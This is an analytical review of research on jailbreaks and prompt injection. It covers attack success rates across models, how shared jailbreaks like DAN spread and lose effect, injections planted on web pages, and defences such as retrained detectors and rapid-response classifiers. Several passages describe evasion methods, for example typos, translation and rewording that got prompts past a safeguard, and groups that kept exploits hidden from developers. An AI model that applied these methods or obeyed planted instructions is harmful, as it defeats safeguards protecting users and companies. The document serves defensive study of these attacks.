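Running the same attacks on different models compares them more directly. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The real improvement was probably smaller, because participants had adapted attacks to the older model and nobody had yet adapted any to the newer one.

By July 2026, progress differed between companies. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, down from 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0%, was hardly better than GPT-5.5, at 20.8%.

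A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. By the retry formula, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 38% of cases. That is almost twice the actual figure, so the model's weaknesses were probably concentrated in some of the cases.

Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the earlier contest, had done far worse on a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Both rates are much higher than Opus 5's 2.0%, but the two tests may have used different attacks.

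In December 2026, Gray Swan opened the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, with attacks drawn from 19 Arena challenges, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind. About a year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest of 13 models to break.

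Open-weight models had not kept up. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Related models did far better in Reflection's own test, which planted one fixed message. The message failed in all 949 attempts against Kimi K3 on one of the test's two benchmarks, and it worked against Nemotron 3 Ultra 1.2% of the time. The tests covered different models, but the gap is so large that the choice of attack probably explains much of it.

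The leading closed models have very likely become harder to break with the kinds of attack that Arena collects. It is less certain how well this protects them against new kinds. After each contest, Gray Swan gives AI companies the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones so that the companies can train their models to resist them. Private test items prevent a model from memorising the exact test, but items from the same group of attackers may still resemble its training data.

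Authorised attackers also benefit from the collected data. Gray Swan uses Arena attacks to train Shade, a program that attacks models automatically. Few of Shade's individual prompt injection attempts worked against Reflection's model, Beam, but with up to 200 attempts it succeeded in most scenarios. Reflection warns against comparing models on this test, because Shade learned its injections by attacking Claude.

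### What prizes and contest rules change

Both contests offered about $86 in prizes per participant. That is enough for a hobbyist, but few professionals would give up paid work for it. The 2025 rules also rewarded quantity and speed, so it made sense to reuse a working template many times instead of looking for a different weakness. By contrast, a criminal who wants to empty a company's bank account needs only one attack that works on that company's agent, and may spend months on it.

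Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off the filters they normally run around their models, so the contest, like the transfer experiments, tested only the models' training. The IPI Black Challenge, a newer three-week Gray Swan bounty that Reflection is co-sponsoring, comes closer to real conditions because people attack agents in the software that customers use. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reported in October that the relaunched Arena offered $300,000 in prizes for attacks on AI agents.

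Bans would probably change the results most. The contest let people fail thousands of times, and they broke every model. If each failure carried a 2% risk of a ban, as in the earlier example, an attacker with the contest's average success rates would succeed before his first ban about 82% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 20% of the time against Opus 4.5.

Participants also saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, information that criminals usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is reasonable for an average participant, but the rates include thousands of clumsy attempts. Someone who had kept one of the 44 attacks that broke Opus could expect it to work on any of the other models at least 44% of the time, if the scenario was similar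 and the developer had not yet trained against the attack.

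## How jailbreaks spread and last online

An attacker who keeps a working jailbreak private can reuse it until the developer trains against it. If the attacker posts it, thousands of other people can use it, but the developer can also see it. Which side gains more depends on how quickly other people adopt the jailbreak and how long it keeps working. Researchers have tried to measure both from public posts. The most complete measurement covers 2023, when ChatGPT was new and people shared jailbreaks fairly openly, so it is a better guide to that period than to the present.

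### Four different speeds

A claim that jailbreaks "move fast" could refer to how soon someone posts an exploit, how soon it spreads, how soon most of its users try it, or how soon the developer blocks it. Suppose someone posts an exploit for the bookshop's chatbot on a chat server on 1 March. A copy appears on a public website on 24 March, most of the people who will ever use it do so in May, and the developer blocks it in November. The exploit spread in three weeks, took two months to catch on, and lasted eight months.

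| Speed | Clock starts | Clock stops | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First posting | A model's release or update | Someone posts a jailbreak for it | Dated posts |
| Appearance elsewhere | First post | A copy or variant appears on another platform | Dated posts from several platforms |
| Wide use | First post | Many people have sent it to a model | The developer's logs, or a substitute such as votes |
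| Loss of effect | First post | It stops working | The same test on successive versions of a model |

Dated posts are easy to collect, so researchers know most about how jailbreaks move between platforms. They know least about how widely each one is used, because only a model's developer can count the people who send it a given prompt.

Jailbreaks can appear online almost as soon as a model is released. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the sharing of jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord back to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper's own collection starts in December 2022 and contains fewer than ten jailbreaks from that month, so it can't date the earliest ones precisely.

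### A year of shared jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They used 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, based mainly on the tags users had chosen. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

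The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of these (78.7%) shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreaks each. The busiest account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days. It first targeted GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and soon moved on to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Jailbreak posting on forums looks much less concentrated than activity in the Gray Swan contest, where one-ninth of the participants made 88% of the attempts. But the contest logged every failure, while a forum contains only what people chose to post, so someone who tried 500 versions before sharing one counts the same as someone who pasted a friend's prompt.

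To follow an exploit between platforms, the researchers had to decide when two prompts were versions of the same one. They compared spelling, using the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one prompt into the other. On the usual scale,

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer prompt

They linked every pair with a similarity above 0.5, and a standard clustering program sorted the prompts into 131 families. (Shen and colleagues call them communities, but they are groups of texts, not of people.)

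| | Small families | Large families |
|---|---|---|
| Number of families | about 120 | 11 |
| Average number of sources | 2 | 7 |
| Average number of accounts | 2 | 24 |
| Average time from first post to last | 42 days | 208 days |

Shen and colleagues suggest that users copy and adapt the prompts that work, while the rest soon vanish. Their tests only weakly support this. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the large families succeeded in 68.5% of attempts, compared with 64.4% for a random sample from the small ones. Some exploits became popular mostly for reasons other than a higher success rate.

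The difference between 42 and 208 days is also partly arithmetic. If people post n versions of a prompt on random dates within a period of L days, the average time between the first and last post is

L × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

Even with equally steady interest over 270 days, a family of two would span 90 days on average and a family of 30 about 252. The researchers stopped collecting data in December 2023, and three of the 11 large families gained new members that month, so those three may have lasted longer than the data show.

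Comparing jailbreaks by spelling adds another error, because a jailbreak that someone translates into French or retells in their own words looks like a new family. Shen and colleagues therefore probably counted too many small families and underestimated how long families lasted. Some exploits may also have reached other platforms earlier than the researchers recorded, in a form that the comparison missed.

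### From Discord and Reddit to the websites

The oldest large family of jailbreak prompts is DAN ("do anything now"), which asks ChatGPT to play a character without rules. The first version appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord on 9 February.

Jailbreak families usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after their first post on Reddit or Discord. A developer who watched those forums would have had about three weeks before a jailbreak reached the websites, perhaps just enough time to update a classifier. But the average covers at most nine families, because two of the 11 appeared only on the website FlowGPT, and with so few, a handful of slow ones could shift it a lot.

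The family of jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy" spread very slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the comments on Discord, they found users asking one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. This single case suggests that strangers can keep an exploit quiet for months if they want to, though the prompts may also have interested few people elsewhere.

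The 23-day lag was becoming outdated while the researchers were still collecting data. Discord and Reddit supplied most of the jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September more than 75% came from websites. On sites such as FlowGPT, users packaged a jailbreak together with a model, so visitors no longer had to copy anything, and Discord and Reddit became places to advertise. A developer who waits for exploits to reach websites gets no warning when they start there.

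None of this measures how many people used a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues collected jailbreaks from 183 accounts on the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The forum gained 12,800 members in its first six months, but members may read jailbreaks without trying them. Votes on JailbreakChat give only a rough idea of usage.

### How long the prompts kept working

Shen and colleagues also measured how jailbreak prompts lost effectiveness across three versions of GPT-3.5. They tested 55 prompts from the large families and 129 from small ones, using each prompt with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's rules forbade and asking every question five times. The table gives success rates per attempt.

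| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompts | Small families, average | Small families, best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The first column is high because GPT-3.5 answered many of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, including 97% of those on political lobbying. It normally refused questions on illegal activity, but the large-family prompts raised the share the March version answered from 5% to 52%.

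The jailbreaks worked about as well on the June version as before, but most failed on the November version. A typical DAN prompt posted in January would therefore have stopped working between five and ten months later. The range is wide because Shen and colleagues tested only three versions. The ChatGPT website may also have had protections that these versions lacked.

Posting habits are a poor guide to when an exploit stops working. Shen and colleagues suggest that the DAN family died out because OpenAI kept patching its model. However, the family's last new prompt appeared on 11 October, almost four weeks before OpenAI released the model version that defeated most of the jailbreaks. Users may have lost interest or found something they liked better.

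A jailbreak prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working. Five prompts succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on the March 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. This doesn't show that OpenAI failed to stop it for eight months, since the prompts that had worked best on the earlier versions of GPT-3.5 were among those that mostly failed in November.

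### Blocking the text of a jailbreak

After the November update, adding a typical old jailbreak to a question made GPT-3.5 less likely to answer it. Attempts succeeded 10.3% of the time with the jailbreak and 41.6% without it. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when one of these prompts came first. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak itself, whatever question followed.

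If the safeguard detected particular wording, small changes might get past it. The researchers tried random typing errors, machine translation into Chinese and back, and two ways of having a language model reword the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | All prompts, average | Most effective prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Errors in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Errors in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
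| Errors in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |
| Translation and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Rewording, first method | 37.6% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, second method | 35.9% | 71.4% |

For the most effective prompts, random errors in a tenth of the words undid most of the update's effect. Even without understanding the safeguard or writing well, an attacker typically needed fewer than ten altered versions to outperform the original prompt, and no more than four for the most effective prompts.

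OpenAI's update looks more effective when results are averaged across jailbreak prompts. No change to the prompts brought the average success rate back to its earlier 68.5%, or even up to the 41.6% from asking without a jailbreak. Errors in 10% of words also produced a lower average than errors in 5%, although the best prompts improved further. The additional errors probably ruined some prompts while hiding others from the safeguard. The update therefore held up fairly well against someone who altered a jailbreak at random, but badly against someone who tested several altered versions and kept the best.

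Obscure jailbreaks also survived the update better. Three prompts from small families still worked in more than 80% of attempts afterward, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT. A developer who collects popular jailbreaks to block them would miss prompts like these. Part of the gap may be luck, because the researchers tested more than twice as many prompts from small families and so had more chances to find an effective one.

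Three filters available in 2023 that a company could add to GPT-3.5 lowered the average success rate of jailbreak prompts on the March version by only 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 percentage points. But the best of them, OpenAI's own moderation service, lowered the success rate of the most effective prompts by 43.1 points.

### Where attacks turned up in 2025

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected a newer set of prompts between January and May 2025. Its program searched Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Removing near-duplicates left 198 prompts. Discord supplied 43% of them, Reddit 31%, GitHub 18% and the forums 8%, while X doesn't appear in the breakdown.

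Gasmi and colleagues conclude that people develop jailbreaks on Discord before the prompts move to slower platforms. Their data can't establish this, because they analysed a single snapshot and did not track any prompt from one place to another. The percentages show where the program found each prompt, which depends on where it searched. The three Reddit forums the researchers name do not include r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the obvious place to look, so Reddit's share is probably too low.

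The team then made 71 altered versions of each prompt, some in ciphers and others as stories or emotional appeals, and sent them to nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of attempts produced clearly harmful content. The models refused 52.9% outright and gave partial or ambiguous answers to 44.9%, so a less strict judge might have reported a much higher success rate.

| Source of the prompt | Prompts | Success per attempt |
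|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% |

The 2.0% and the 68.5% from 2023 come from tests too different to show that shared jailbreaks have almost stopped working. Shen and colleagues used prompts as people had posted them, whereas many of the 71 alterations in the other test probably spoiled a prompt that would otherwise have worked.

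An average over 71 versions is also a poor measure of whether a prompt works in its best form. Each model received 198 × 71 = 14,058 prompts. At a 2.0% success rate, about 281 of them succeeded, so each of the original 198 could have worked at least once. On GPT-4.5, the most resistant model, the rate was 0.6%, or about 84 successes, so at least 114 of the 198 prompts failed in every version. This result is better evidence of progress than the overall average.

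Newer models were not always harder to attack. OpenAI's models became more resistant over time, but attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet and 3.7% against Claude 4 Opus, compared with 1.3% against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's later models did best in Gray Swan's contests, so a trend across a few releases can reverse quickly.

Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. In a separate analysis that sorts prompts by risk score, the success rates are 11.3% for low-risk prompts and 16.9% for moderate-risk ones. No mixture of those two rates averages 2.0%, and Gasmi and colleagues do not explain the difference. The ranking of platforms may be right, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

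No prompt scored above 47 out of 100 for risk, and Gasmi and colleagues suggest that criminals and state-backed groups keep the most dangerous exploits to themselves. The scores are weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. The version of the score they used gives equal weight to how harmful a prompt is, how sophisticated it is and how many people have adopted it. A prompt that nobody has shared can therefore score at most 66, which counts as moderate risk, since the "high risk" category starts at 67.

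### Jailbreak attempts in ordinary conversations

Chat logs are better evidence of which jailbreaks people use than posts, which show what people share. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines more than 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. Most come from members of the public using chatbots, and some from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

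Nobody had labelled the jailbreaks in these logs, so the researchers used automated toxicity scores, which range from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's words scored at least 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures.

Creo and colleagues expected jailbreaks to be more complex than ordinary conversation, much as robbing a bank is more complicated than withdrawing money. In a sample of 103,981 conversations, they measured message length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how far a program could compress the text and several similar properties. For each, they calculated

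δ = P(jailbreak scores higher) − P(ordinary conversation scores higher)

where one message of each kind is drawn at random. A value of 0 means that neither tends to be higher. Of the 36 comparisons between groups, 33 gave values too small to matter. The largest was 0.20, for the length of messages in successful jailbreaks. Ignoring ties, this means that a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary one about 60% of the time.

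The complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same over time. The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which the researchers attribute to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that users have reached a limit while safety training keeps improving, and that talk of an endless arms race is mistaken. They also warn that academics could upset this balance by publishing more complex attacks than people would invent on their own.

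The evidence for the trend over time comes from one dataset, WildChat, and mostly from a drop in a single month. OpenAI released the June version of GPT-3.5 that same month, and Shen and colleagues found that the old jailbreaks worked almost as well on that version as before. Both results can be right, because a reply can be harmful without being toxic. This study would count polite, accurate instructions for breaking into a computer as an ordinary conversation, and an exchange of crude jokes as a successful jailbreak. Falling toxicity means that the models were swearing and insulting less, but it is much weaker evidence that they were giving less dangerous help.

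The complexity ceiling has a similar weakness. Vocabulary and sentence length don't measure how much effort went into finding a prompt. A user may have found a short, plain prompt after hundreds of failed attempts, or taken two seconds to paste a long, elaborate one.

The finding does fit other evidence that complexity helps attackers little. Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 50% longer than other prompts, and were longest in the three months when OpenAI introduced new versions of ChatGPT. Users seem to have responded to updates by writing longer jailbreaks, but longer prompts did not work significantly better. If simple attacks still succeed, users have no reason to write complicated ones, and a ceiling on complexity doesn't limit what they can achieve.

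### Instructions planted on web pages

A jailbreak has to reach people who want to use it, while a prompt injection only has to sit on a web page until a model reads it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for injections on 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public web archive from October 2025.

Researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and checked the matches by hand to exclude tutorials and news articles about them. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two other search services, which list internet-connected computers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 sites.

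Few of them were attempts at theft. The categories below overlap, because one injection can have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Making the model produce nonsense or fail | 8,894 |
| Telling it not to reuse personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
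| Extracting secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in the web archive, mostly to keep out programs that copy their pages. These operators object to AI companies, not their customers, but a customer whose assistant visits such a site may still get a useless answer. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to human readers, and many were in technical information that a browser receives but never displays.

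54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and one of them appeared on 1,018 sites, half the total. So many copies of one rare text probably come from a single operator or piece of software. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that developers could stop most injections by blocking the common templates. However, a search for known phrases mainly finds known templates, so it would have missed injections in other languages, in pictures or in new wording. The researchers call their count a lower bound.

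To find out how long injections last, they looked up older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive.

| Before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Share of these that already had an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

The two-thirds figure covers only injections that were still online in October 2025, so it can't be used as the share of all injections that last a year. The researchers looked backwards from pages that still had an injection that month, and missed every injection removed earlier. Suppose site owners add 100 injections a month, and remove half of them after one month and the other half after 24. At any moment, the web then contains 50 short-lived injections and 1,200 long-lived ones. Someone looking at a snapshot would conclude that nearly all injections last two years, even though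 half of those added last only a month.

When Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages in January 2026, about 34% of the injections in HTML elements were gone. If the rest kept disappearing at that rate, half of the original injections would be gone after about five months. Injections in other places, such as technical headers, may last longer because people editing a page's content don't have to work around them.

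In the same paper, Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise a page, which they gave it in four formats, from plain text to the web server's complete response.

| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Pointed it out | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
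| Large open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The page's format affected how often models followed injections as much as the choice of model did. The 13 models followed 3.9% of injections in plain text but only 1.1% when they received the page's HTML, which often reveals that the author hid the text. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, at 8.0%. Some of the rates for longer formats are low partly because models crashed when pages didn't fit into their memory, not because they resisted the injection. In six runs, a model warned about the injection and then followed it.

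The website owners' success rate of 0.6% is close to the 0.5% that contest participants achieved against Claude Opus 4.5, but the owners used a much weaker attack. The contestants saw the agent's replies and revised their text, while most website owners write a fixed line and never learn whether it worked. The owners' success rate could rise if they began testing their injections on the models that visit their sites. Interest seems to be growing, since Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google report of a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

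### Sharing out of public view

Reddit has since banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the main public sources of jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that the ban came on 18 December 2025, when the subreddit had over 229,000 users. That is about 17 times as many as Shen and colleagues had counted two years earlier. PiunikaWeb also reports that X was changing its rules at the same time to make jailbreaking a punishable offence. RoboRhythms' blog post *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* attributes the ban to Reddit's own rules, not a legal demand. Both are minor outlets, and neither establishes where the members went.

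The ban makes it harder for newcomers to find working prompts. It also removes a place where developers could read newly posted exploits and researchers could date them. Shen and colleagues took 225 of their 1,405 jailbreaks from that forum. If its members have moved to closed groups, more exploits may now spread as "Anarchy" did, slowly and among people who ask each other to keep quiet.

Closed groups were already the main gap in the evidence. Shen and colleagues joined Discord servers that they found through a public directory, and Gasmi and colleagues kept to public forums in English. Neither team collected prompts from Telegram or criminal marketplaces, although Shen and colleagues note that underground services built on public models were using jailbreaks by 2023. Researchers can see privately shared prompts only when somebody leaks them. "Anarchy" counts as a slow exploit because it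 eventually leaked, but an exploit that never leaves its group isn't included in the 23-day average. The measured speeds therefore cover only exploits that their owners allowed to spread or failed to keep private.

Keeping an exploit secret hides it more reliably from researchers than from the company under attack, because every attempt on a hosted model passes through that company's servers. Once its staff recognise an exploit, they can search old logs for its first use, count the accounts that sent it and see when it stopped working. Reworded copies would make that search harder, as they did for Shen and colleagues.

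## Experiments on updating defences

Once a company's staff recognise an exploit in their logs, they need to block it and the variants that will follow. They usually do this by retraining a safeguard classifier. Researchers have measured how many examples such an update needs, how often the company must repeat it, and whether a classifier can label its own training data. The updates worked well in most of these experiments, but the attackers rarely had a chance to respond.

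### Replaying the jailbreaks of 2023

Piet and colleagues simulated traffic from votes on JailbreakChat to test a detector on jailbreaks in the order people had used them. They retrieved 188 archived copies of the site from 2023 and found 76 suitable exploits. Each exploit entered the simulation on the day its votes peaked.

A program then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half the draws simulated novices, who choose an exploit in proportion to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). The rest simulated experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast an exploit is gaining votes. Suppose exploit A has 300 votes and gains 2 a day, while exploit B has 100 and gains 8. Novices choose B 25% of the time and experienced users choose it 80% of the time, so B makes up slightly more than half of that day's jailbreaks on average.

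This produced 3,000 prompts. About 900 more came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after the team relabelled it by hand and removed stories that worked for only one request. The researchers added a different harmful question to each exploit that lacked a payload, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the questions. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a set of real conversations in which the team found and relabelled 54 hidden jailbreaks.

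The simulation probably understates how quickly jailbreaks changed. Its 3,000 prompts contain only 76 exploits, each repeated about 39 times on average. An old exploit can also keep its votes after it stops working, so the simulated novices keep choosing it. Because each exploit appears only after it becomes popular, the simulation never tests the detector on the weeks when a few people are quietly using it.

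### A detector that labels its own training data

The researchers trained the detector, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, on the first month of prompts, using human-checked labels. Without updates, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, but it deteriorated much less than the Android malware detectors did. Over the whole period, it missed about 4% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

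Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts. The detector classified that week's new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data, treating every verdict as correct. They trained the next version on everything collected so far. The miss rate fell to 0.3% at the same false positive rate, as good as the result of retraining with correct labels for every prompt.

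A detector can learn from its own labels when exploits change in small steps. A detector trained on one version of an exploit will usually recognise a slightly altered one, and training on the altered version helps it to recognise the next. If someone invents a completely different exploit, the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label.

The method also needs a good detector to start with. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a looser setting, with a false positive rate of 1%.

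| Detector and starting data | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, one month | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Full model, one week | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Model a third the size, one month | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Full model with only its last layer trained, one month | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In two of the four cases, the detector did worse after retraining on its own labels than with no retraining. Retraining on correct labels worked every time. Attempts to save computing also failed. When the researchers retrained the full model on only the half of the data it was least sure about, it missed 2.2%, slightly more than with no retraining. They ran most of these variations only once, so small differences mean little, but retraining on the detector's own labels clearly worked as well as retraining on correct ones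 in only one set-up.

### A million prompts a day

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day and one in a thousand is an attack. The full model with a month of starting data would then produce these daily errors:

| Detector | False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 40 |
| Retrained weekly | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 3 |
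| Never retrained | 1% | about 10,000 | 20 |
| Retrained weekly | 1% | about 10,000 | 2 |

Weekly retraining stops about 37 more attacks a day at the stricter setting without adding false alarms. With weekly retraining, the looser setting makes little sense, because it catches one more attack a day but raises 9,000 more false alarms.

About half the alarms from even the best detector in the table are false, since it flags 997 attacks and about 1,000 harmless prompts. If a person needed two minutes to review each flagged prompt, the company would need about eight full-time reviewers. The three missed attacks may all use the same new exploit, in which case everyone who knows it gets past the detector.

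These proportions also matter for self-labelling. About one prompt in six in Piet and colleagues' dataset is a jailbreak, so at a 0.1% false positive rate, about 99.5% of the prompts the detector labels as attacks are attacks. If only one prompt in a thousand were an attack, that share would fall to about half. If the company retrained the detector on labels made at that threshold, about half of the prompts it learned to block would be harmless. The company could keep only the labels the detector is most confident about, or have people check them, but either change might lose the gains seen in the experiment.

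### Testing what a suspected exploit can do

Piet and colleagues built a second system, *active monitoring*, for exploits unlike anything in the training data. It tests a suspected exploit on other requests. In the bookshop, staff who suspected that a customer's story had tricked the chatbot would keep the story, replace his question about the murderer with questions about ten other novels, and see whether the chatbot gave away those endings too.

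The system starts with answers that an automated filter has flagged as harmful. A language model separates the exploit from the payload in each prompt, and the system combines the exploit with ten known harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm. It sends these to a small model and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the answers. If there are five or more, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. It counts kinds of harm rather than harmful answers because a long story in the prompt can make the model ignore the new request and answer the original one ten times.

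At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. The self-trained detector did better on these familiar jailbreaks, but much worse on two automated attacks that were not in its training data. It caught 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from these attacks, while active monitoring caught 51% and 79%.

Active monitoring misses exploits written for a single payload, and it depends on the first filter to detect a harmful answer. The researchers consider it better suited to alerting analysts than to retraining a detector automatically, because it raises false alarms.

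### Attackers who never meet the detector

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. The people who wrote these prompts in 2023 were trying to get past ChatGPT and never faced this detector. Their prompts are therefore static attacks, even though they change from month to month.

The 0.3% is the share of attacks that get through if no blocked attacker rewords a prompt and tries again. Deploying the detector would give attackers a reason to do that, and exploits might then change too fast for weekly retraining to keep up. The fixed detector got worse even though attackers weren't adapting to it, which is good evidence that developers should keep retraining, but the experiment is weak evidence of how few attacks would get through a retrained detector.

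### Learning from one example

An earlier experiment came closer to simulating an attacker who adapts. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rapid Response* that since nobody had built a defence that stops every jailbreak, developers should aim to block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. The researchers gave each defence a few successful prompts, sometimes only one, from each of six published attack strategies. They then tested it on new prompts of the same kind and on an unfamiliar variant, such as one with a different cipher or a longer prompt.

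The experiments compared five methods, all of which relied on a language model to write variants of each captured jailbreak for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 per strategy.

| Method | What the developer updates | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | The classifier itself, through retraining | Best on familiar and unfamiliar attacks |
| Regex | A list of text patterns to block | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on variants |
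| Embedding | A simple classifier that reads a numerical summary of the prompt | Also lost much of its effect on variants |
| Guard few-shot | The classifier's instructions, which now include the five most similar known attacks | Lost less on variants than the previous two |
| Defence prompt | A text added to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on variants, but gained little from more imitations |

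Retraining the classifier after one example of each attack strategy reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on unfamiliar variants, averaged over three models. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier trained on all of them. Refusals of harmless prompts hardly rose, though Peng and colleagues point out that the classifier had trained on harmless prompts from the same source as the test.

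The researchers wrote the unfamiliar variants in advance, so these were also static attacks. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system updates may design attacks around it.

The experiment did not measure time, so "rapid" refers to the number of examples. Suppose people use a new exploit 100 times a day, and the company takes ten days to notice it and one day to update the classifier. People would use the exploit 1,100 times before the update. Cutting the update to half a day prevents 50 of those uses, while noticing the exploit in five days prevents 500. Better retraining therefore helps little if nobody notices the attack. For the most dangerous requests, even a fast response may come too late, because a single answer could do serious harm.

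### From the benchmark to a working product

Later systems try to detect new attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags prompts that look unlike its training data and learns from them. In its tests on ten published attack methods, an existing classifier stopped as few as 12% of attacks from methods it had not been trained on. AdaptiveGuard flagged 96% of such prompts as unfamiliar and blocked every attack after a median of two updates. However, some of these methods, such as DAN, were already more than two years old.

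*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar process in a product from the security company Sangfor. Staff look for new jailbreak techniques in customers' reports, internal tests, recent papers and security forums. They confirm each technique, describe it and collect at least 30 examples. One program generates training data from this evidence, and another checks the data against it. Thirty examples is many more than the one that sufficed in the benchmark, and attackers can keep using the technique while staff collect them.

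Sangfor separately handles dangerous topics that its classifier was never trained on, because the wording of such requests doesn't look suspicious. Its system sets aside conversations that score as more unusual than 99% of the training data. If ordinary traffic resembled that data, this would select about 10,000 of every million conversations, so the threshold can only narrow the search.

### Updating constitutional classifiers

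Sharma and colleagues train Anthropic's constitutional classifiers on conversations generated from a written list. They also use altered versions of those conversations, so that the classifiers recognise disguised requests, and large collections of harmless prompts and answers, to reduce false positives.

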